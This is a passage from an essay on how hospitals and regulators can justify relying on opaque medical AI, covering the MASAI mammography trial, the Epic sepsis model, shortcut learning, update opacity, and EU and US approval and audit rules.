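In most of these experiments, no patient's treatment depended on whether a doctor accepted bad advice. A hospital also needs to know what happens to real patients when their doctors use a program, and a randomised trial can measure this even if no one understands how the program works. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the program. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so a large difference in their outcomes is probably due to the program and how doctors used it. London's comparison with lithium and aspirin requires this kind of evidence.

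### The Swedish screening trial

The fullest example is MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The program was Transpara 1.7, a commercial product whose code the researchers could not share. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it worked in the AI group:

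1. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images without the marks first, then switched them on.
4. The program flagged roughly the top 1% as "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

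A radiologist therefore read every mammogram. The program alone determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how well the scores sorted about the first 40,000 women in that group.

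| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The radiologists did not automatically recall every woman the program flagged. In the full trial, it flagged 655 women as extra high risk, and the radiologists recalled 38.9% of them. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 they made.

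The researchers hoped that a high score would make radiologists more alert and a low one would make them less likely to raise a false alarm. Lång and colleagues took the steady false-positive rate as a sign that the scores had caused no harmful automation bias. But that rate can only show whether radiologists accepted too many flags. If low scores made them careless, they would have missed cancers, which would be discovered later.

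### Cancers found between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, and the trial's main purpose was to count them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group (about 93 women).

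The researchers had set the test in advance: AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in missed cancers. It passed, with an estimated ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) nevertheless credits AI with a 12% reduction, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the fall was not significant. The trial gives good evidence that radiologists could do far fewer readings without many more cancers being missed, but not that AI reduced the number missed.

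Sensitivity did improve significantly, with interval cancers counted as misses:

- AI-supported screening: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Double reading: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. The trial assigned women to the two groups at random, so both should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Unless chance explains the difference, about 65 women in the double-reading group still had undiagnosed cancers when the count ended.

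Some of those cancers would have grown, and the program brought their diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would only have exposed women to unnecessary treatment. The types of tumour mostly suggest earlier diagnosis of cancers that would have grown. Low-grade in situ cancers, the ones most likely to be harmless, did not increase, but grade I invasive cancers, the least aggressive-looking kind, rose from 67 to 100. The next round of screening should help show which explanation is right, because radiologists should find fewer advanced cancers in the AI group if the program brought diagnoses forward.

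### What the Swedish result covers

MASAI tested one version of one program, on images from one make of X-ray machine, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which radiologists then read in the usual way. The researchers still counted those women in the AI group, so the results include the software's failures.

Even with the same version, the scores may mean something different elsewhere. The company had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. In Sweden, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, while *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 10.1% in Norway. The Norwegian women were older on average and were imaged on Siemens rather than GE machines. A Norwegian hospital that copied the Swedish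 rule would send 40% more examinations to a second reader than it would expect from the trial.

An overall benefit can also hide a loss for some patients. Invasive lobular cancer can be hard to see on a mammogram, and radiologists found 31 cases in the AI group and 40 in the other. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a hospital using the program would have reason to watch for it.

The MASAI trial also did not test whether a program could safely clear mammograms without a radiologist, which was the practical question behind the dispute between Baron and Fan. A radiologist found all six cancers in the lowest-scoring group. If nobody had read those 30,464 examinations, those six women would have been told their results were clear. Some hospitals might accept that to save so much time, but they could not cite MASAI as proof that the practice was safe.

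### A program that works without a doctor

Programs already make some decisions alone in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company that developed it, and his colleagues had tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, judged against expert graders who had better images.

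That study measured accuracy and had no comparison group. Risa Wolf and colleagues later ran a randomised trial, ACCESS (2024), with 164 diabetic patients aged 8 to 21. The program examined the eyes of all 81 patients in the AI group. Staff referred the other group to an eye specialist in the usual way, and only 22% had an examination within six months. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal result from the program, 64% then saw a specialist.

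The program can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than a specialist. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy and specialists never miss it. If only 22 keep their appointments with a specialist, 22 cases are found. If the program examines all 100 and detects 87 cases, and 64% of those patients follow up, about 56 see a specialist. The gain comes from examining people on the spot, so it would be smaller in a clinic where most patients already kept their appointments.

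### A trial in which the program made little difference

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps doctors is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like an adenoma.

Carolina Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,213 people in Spain who had a positive stool test to colonoscopy with or without such a program. Doctors found advanced growths, the most dangerous kind, in 34.8% of patients with the program and 34.6% without it. The program did help them find more growths of 5 millimetres or less.

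The program would have looked successful in a trial that counted every growth. But small growths seldom become cancers, and removing each one adds a little time and risk. Hospital staff who read that "AI improves detection" should therefore ask which growths the doctors detected. Despite the Spanish result, the program may still be useful elsewhere, because doctors who often miss large growths have more to gain from it.

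### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Most programs reach patients without a trial like MASAI. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Guidelines strongly recommended screening for sepsis, the model was available in software the hospitals already used, and Epic's own figures were good.

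Those figures were for the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Tossing a coin would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found 0.63. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet generated alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

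Some independent tests outside Michigan also fell short of Epic's figures, but results varied greatly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for independent tests, so the model did as well as Epic claimed in one place and worse than chance in another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a similar gap between company and independent figures for Epic's other models.

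The case is a problem for anyone who treats wide acceptance as a sign of reliability. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. So a hospital that trusted the tool because hundreds of others used it may have been relying on hospitals that trusted it for the same reason.

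Complexity was not the problem either, because anyone with the first model's weights could have followed it. It was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. Even a list of its inputs might have raised suspicion, because they included antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on those orders may give them no new information.

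In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed these problems. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow than the first, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits. The second did better at all four health systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

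| Health system | AUC of new version | Cutoff that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Each hospital still has to find its own cutoff. If Michigan used Emory's, it would miss far more than 40% of its sepsis cases. The table also leaves out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, mostly because the patients became septic within an hour, before a blood count was available.

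These hospitals were using the new alerts during the study, and the researchers counted patients as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. This probably did not happen often, since the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals adopted the new version.

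Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the difficulty by having the model score patients at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing doctors the scores. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits. But most of those visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, who are fairly easy to tell from patients with sepsis. Among people who were admitted, for whom a warning would be more useful, the AUC was 0.75. The number of sepsis cases also ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on which official definition the researchers applied, so whether a prediction counted as correct depended partly on that choice.

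None of these studies shows whether the alerts save lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Clues from the wrong place

A program can do well in tests by learning something that happens to accompany the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found it in networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the others did. A network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, helped by details such as the metal marker that staff place in the corner.

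A simplified example shows how well a program can do using only this clue. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images from a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia and 3,000 from one where 1% do. A program flags every image from the first hospital and clears every image from the second.

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital (all flagged) | 340 | 660 |
| Second hospital (all cleared) | 30 | 2,970 |

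It has a sensitivity of 92% (340 of 370) and a specificity of 82% (2,970 of 3,630), though it has learned nothing about lungs. It would be useless at a third hospital. Zech's network had learned something about lungs as well, so its performance fell less. Trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, it had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two sources and 0.82 on images from Indiana.

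The same thing happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers often took images of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from a second. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) showed that networks trained this way relied partly on text markers and on how patients were positioned. The networks did almost perfectly on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere.

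A larger test at the same hospitals would not have exposed these shortcuts, because the misleading clues would have been in the new images too. Heat maps helped Zech and DeGrave identify the clues, which supports Ferrario and Loi's view that explanations are useful to people looking for faults. But comparing results between hospitals was enough to show that something was wrong.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

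Testing can also miss a fault if the testers check the outputs against the wrong measure. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. It was meant to find the patients who needed the most help, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care.

Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other cannot easily take time off work, so she goes less often and her care costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first woman higher, although the second may need the extra help more.

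In the United States this disadvantaged Black patients, because health systems spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. The algorithm didn't use race, yet among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

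The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a validation study against later bills would have found little wrong. On a reliabilist view, its users were justified in believing that a patient would be expensive, but not that she was among the sickest. The researchers discovered the error by comparing the scores with patients' health records. When they worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the disparity fell by 84%. Anyone who knew that the algorithm predicted cost could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, even without understanding how the algorithm worked.

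### When the program changes

MASAI's results are for Transpara 1.7, but hospitals have been able to use version 2.1 since December 2024. Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, whose outcomes they already knew.

| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 |
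| False alarms by radiologists (3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The new version looks better overall, but it gave some cancers lower scores than before. Among the interval cancers, the score rose to 10 in 23 and fell below 10 in 24. Among the cancers found at screening, it rose to 10 in 58 and fell below 10 in 11. Under the Swedish rule, each cancer whose score fell below 10 would have had one reader instead of two. In three of the 11, both original radiologists had considered the finding at least moderately suspicious.

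Larsen and colleagues found the falls surprising and saw no obvious explanation in the tumour types for why so many other cancers had risen. Hatherley calls this predicament update opacity, which occurs when experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that it undermines reliance because people learn over time when to believe a system, and this knowledge may become outdated without their noticing.

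A more accurate program can therefore make a doctor's results worse. Suppose the old version gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, nearly all of them images with skin folds. A radiologist who uses it has learned this and corrects eight, which leaves two errors. The new version gets six wrong, but they are scattered among images that she has learned to accept. If she corrects one, five errors remain. She would do better with the old version until she learned the new one's weaknesses.

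Hospitals cannot simply refuse updates, since a model's performance may deteriorate as patients and equipment change. Telling doctors about every adjustment would overwhelm them. Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance, so that users hear only about changes large enough to affect how much they should rely on the system. They also mention designing updates to preserve a model's behaviour where continuity matters. In the example, the developers might accept a slightly less accurate model that still failed on skin folds.

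The MASAI researchers plan to keep their mammograms so that they can run later versions of the AI system on them. This would show how a new version scores old images, but not how radiologists respond to the new scores. Finding that out takes monitoring after the update, which some laws require.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Users change over time, as programs do. Many clinicians fear losing their skills, and Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested for such a loss at four Polish colonoscopy centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used AI.

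The researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they had already learned to work without AI.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. Different patients may have come in the second period, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for everything. The doctors were also busier. The study covered 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period and 795 in the first, including those done with AI, and hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced people to lose a skill. They may instead have concentrated less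 on days when no program was drawing boxes for them, and concentration might return more quickly than a lost skill.

A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to adopt AI and others to wait, then test all the doctors without AI. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a good reason to check for the same problem elsewhere, but not proof that using AI makes doctors worse.

### How a trial and a field record can both be right

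Data from the same Polish centres show how two sound comparisons can seem to conflict. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it was real, a trial confined to those months would correctly find that the program helped, even though the centres' records show that doctors using it found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived. Such a trial compares work with and without the program over the same period, so if the program weakens doctors' unaided work, the comparison group does worse and the program looks better.

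MASAI could have had this problem, because the same radiologists worked in both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. If reading with AI had weakened their skills, they would have found fewer cancers in the double-reading group as well. It is reassuring that this group's rate was 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, since the screening programme was finding about 5 per 1,000 when Lång and colleagues planned the trial. But these radiologists kept in practice by reading about half their sessions without AI, which they would not do in a hospital that used it every day.

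Records from routine use can also support a trial. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that German radiologists, who could choose whether to use a program, found about 18% more cancers per 1,000 women when they used it. Because the radiologists made that choice, the women screened with the program may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for. The MASAI trial makes it more believable that the program was responsible, and the German figures give us more reason to think that the Swedish benefit was not peculiar to one reading centre.

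A hospital could combine the two methods by still assigning a small random share of its screening sessions to double reading without AI. Its radiologists would keep practising reading without the program, and it would have a current comparison whenever the program, the machines or the patients changed. However, if the program is as good as it appeared in MASAI, radiologists would miss some cancers in those sessions that they would have found with it. The hospital would have to decide how many such sessions it could justify, and whether to tell the women.

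## Rules, audits and the institutions that vouch for a system

A hospital that buys a mammogram program doesn't decide alone how much evidence is enough, because in the European Union and the United States an outside body must approve the program before a company can sell it. The approval rules are evidence of what a society accepts in place of understanding how the program works. They don't show that society is right to accept this, since legislators also respond to costs and lobbying.

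### From trustworthy AI to the AI Act

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. The experts admitted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For black boxes they suggested other measures, such as records of how developers built the system, audits, and open communication about what it can do. Most of these would count as reliability indicators in Durán's sense.

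The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called its central phrase, "trustworthy AI", conceptual nonsense in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He argued that only humans can be trustworthy. Ryan and Hatherley made much the same argument a year later.

The AI Act kept the phrase. Unlike the guidelines, the Act is law, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need outside approval and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing. The Act requires transparency for high-risk systems because some are opaque and complex, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*.

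### What the developer must tell the hospital

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires developers to supply instructions with a high-risk system and to make it transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

| Information required | What it could mean for the mammogram program |
|---|---|
| Tested accuracy, and known circumstances that may affect it | Sensitivity and specificity, and the makes of X-ray machine used in the tests |
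| Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | Results for women with dense breasts or implants |
| Relevant facts about the training and test data, "when appropriate" | Where the images came from and which tumours counted as cancer |
| The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, "where applicable" | Whether it marks suspicious areas |
| Changes the developer had planned when the system was first assessed | Which updates could alter the scores |

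Because of the words "where applicable", a program that explains nothing could probably comply. A strict regulator might argue that a radiologist cannot "interpret" a score without knowing the reason for it. That reading would exclude most neural networks, and it fits poorly with a list that is mainly about performance.

Developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act, as Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The committees that write these standards will therefore help decide how much opacity is acceptable.

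### A person who can overrule the program

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Even experienced radiologists did badly when given wrong suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so awareness may not be enough. The law can give a radiologist the power to overrule a score, but this is of little use if she has no time to look at the image or sees nothing in it that makes her doubt the score. A stop button, which helps when a surgical robot is moving the wrong way, does not help a woman whom the program has wrongly cleared.

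The Act requires a second opinion only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 14 does not specifically require two radiologists to read a mammogram.

Legislators have also weakened the Act's training duty. Employers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could therefore run a course on automation bias without testing whether its radiologists got better at rejecting bad advice.

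### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision made using a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that made the decision what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, which the organisation could explain without describing the model's weights.

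The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, which include deciding on public benefits and pricing health insurance. Paaßen and colleagues' hypothetical insurance customer could invoke it, and so could a European who received a welfare debt like the one in Baron's example. A woman who has had a mammogram generally could not, because the program is high-risk as a medical device and isn't listed in Annex III.

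She might have a claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people certain rights when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the AI Act's right applies only where the GDPR does not already provide one. The GDPR right probably doesn't apply if a radiologist reads the image and decides, but it might if the hospital lets the program clear women by itself. A patient's legal claim to an explanation could therefore be stronger when no radiologist looks at her image.

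### Duties that do not yet apply

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons are that the standards are late and member states have been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

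Article 86 was not postponed, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

Even the 2028 duties may change. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which AI Act duties it can limit because device law already gives equal protection. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, had wanted the 2028 duties to apply through existing device law alone, but the final compromise kept both sets of rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. In December 2025 the Commission had made a proposal similar to MedTech Europe's, in a separate reform of device law that St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) discuss in *A Single Regulatory Framework for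 AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*.

A company that sold at least one unit of a program before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption lets hospitals keep a program that works, but it also gives companies a reason to put off improvements.

EU device law already requires the makers of mammogram programs to obtain a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products.

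### Understanding or testing in American law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Congress exempted some decision-support programs in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
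3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

A program that recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline and test results behind its advice might be exempt from regulation as a medical device. A program that reads mammograms cannot be exempt, because it analyses images, so its maker must seek FDA authorisation. The FDA can grant this even if no one can follow the network's reasoning. American law thus accepts either a doctor's ability to review the reasons for a program's advice or the regulator's review of its performance.

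In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA advised developers to describe a program's logic, data and validation in plain language. It also warned that automation bias is more likely when a program gives a single answer or the doctor has little time. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Such guidance describes how the FDA plans to act but, unlike the statute, is not binding.

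The exemption depends on doctors being able to review the advice, but they may not actually review it. The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues don't seem to have checked the model's reasoning closely. And if a language model's written reasoning is unfaithful, a doctor who checks it still isn't reviewing the basis of the recommendation.

The FDA has authorised opaque devices many times. By July 2025 its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most reached the market because their makers showed they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This seldom requires a trial in patients on the scale of MASAI, so the list is weak evidence that the devices improve health. But it does show which side of the dispute between Baron and Fan the agency has taken in practice. The FDA even let one program, IDx-DR,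 make a screening decision without a doctor.

### Approving changes in advance

Authorisation applies to a particular version of a model, but developers want to improve it. Since December 2022, American law has let developers ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

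Suppose a company plans to retrain its mammogram program on images from another make of X-ray machine. It promises to test the new version on 5,000 examinations and release it only if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls. The FDA judges the test's design before anyone knows the result, so the company cannot choose a measure that favors the new version afterwards.

This controls average performance, but a better version can still give some cancers lower scores than the old one did, as happened with Transpara in Norway. A plan could limit such drops and require the company to tell radiologists about them.

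### Trust in the body that tests

These rules suggest an institutional answer to opacity, like the one Gazit proposed in 2025. A user may trust a system she cannot understand because a competent body tests it, discloses its failures and can withdraw it. Giddens and Mingels both described people who already depend on institutions in this way. The institutional answer adds conditions under which that dependence would be justified.

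How much an approval is worth depends on what the approving body would have rejected. Suppose 80 of every 100 submitted programs are good enough, and a regulator approves 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. It approves 76 good programs and 4 bad ones, so an approved program has a 95% chance of being good. If the regulator becomes lax and approves 80% of the bad ones, that chance falls to about 83%, barely above the 80% for untested programs, even though the certificate looks the same.

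An assessor can ask for things a hospital never sees, such as training data. Zhang and Zhang (2023) report in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* that IBM trained Watson for Oncology on hypothetical patients and on the opinions of a few experts for each type of cancer. Anyone with access to the training data could have discovered this without understanding the model. But a company may hide things from its assessor. The French firm PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem. Current EU law requires unannounced visits at least once every five years.

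Manufacturers choose and pay the notified body that assesses their devices, so a strict one risks losing customers. New EU rules cover notified bodies' quotations and timelines, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). The rules should help manufacturers who have faced inconsistent costs and long uncertainty, but manufacturers will still pay the bodies that assess them. Companies' fees also fund part of the FDA's work, but a company the FDA turns down cannot take its application to a competing US regulator.

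Assessors may also be scarce. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warns in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that these bodies might need a new designation under the AI Act. It complains that legislators made little use of almost two years. Team-NB's members have an interest in easier terms, but a hospital cannot rely on an unauthorised assessor.

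Zhang and Zhang report that the FDA recalled a surgical robot, the ROSA Brain 3.0, in 2019 because software errors put its arm in the wrong position. Surgeons can see a misplaced arm, but a tumour missed by a diagnostic program may be discovered a year later at another hospital, where nobody connects the error with the program. The power to withdraw a product is therefore of little use unless somebody collects data on patients' outcomes. University researchers did this for the Epic sepsis model, which spread without FDA authorisation.

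The body that vouches for a system may itself be hard to understand. Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions* describes how patients deal with health systems such as Britain's NHS without seeing how they reach decisions, and calls this institutional opacity. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, likewise focus on institutions that may deserve distrust rather than on the software. Replacing an opaque program with an opaque regulator would help patients little. But while no one can put a network's weights into words that outsiders can check, regulators can do this with their test methods, refusals and recalls.

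Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that relying on a particular output is warranted only if the system communicates its limits, lets users inspect and contest the basis of the output, and treats them as people whose own knowledge counts. An official certificate would meet none of these conditions. They designed the conditions for systems that produce text, but extend them to other systems whose outputs people treat as evidence, as a radiologist does with a score.

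A strict demand for inspection would also rule out much of ordinary medicine. The man with high potassium could not inspect the basis of his result, but he could contest it by having a second test. A hospital could similarly let a patient or radiologist ask for another reading that doesn't use the program. Requiring this option seems better than requiring that opaque systems be open to inspection, because it gives people a way to correct a mistake even if nobody can explain it.

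### Auditing the developers of general models

The most capable general-purpose models are harder to certify than a program that reads mammograms. A notified body can check whether the program finds tumours in a defined group of women. A general model has no such limit on its tasks, and the worst failures people worry about may be too rare to appear in any feasible test. Outsiders may therefore learn more by watching how a company builds and controls its models than by testing a finished one.

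In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in September 2026. An embedded evaluator could see failed tests and internal warnings that a company would leave out of a report. But the companies made these promises voluntarily and could withdraw them.

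On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Illinois's audit law, by contrast, binds the developers it covers, although Congress could override it. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left these in place.

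| Arrangement | Status in October 2026 | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| EU certification of medical devices | In force | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for medical devices | Due on 2 August 2028 | Not yet |
| US authorisation of medical devices | In force | Yes |
| FDA guidance on decision support and planned changes | Published | No, but the statutes behind it are |
| AI Act duties for the most capable general models | In force | Yes |
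| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised | No |
| White House accord | Signed | No |
| Illinois audit law | Enacted | Yes, for developers within its scope |

The voluntary arrangements are weakest after a failure. If a mammogram program proves dangerous, the authorities can order its maker to stop selling it, even if the company disputes the evidence. An evaluator who finds a serious fault in a general model can tell the developer, and perhaps the public if the contract allows. The promises of September 2026 still leave the developer to decide whether to release the model.
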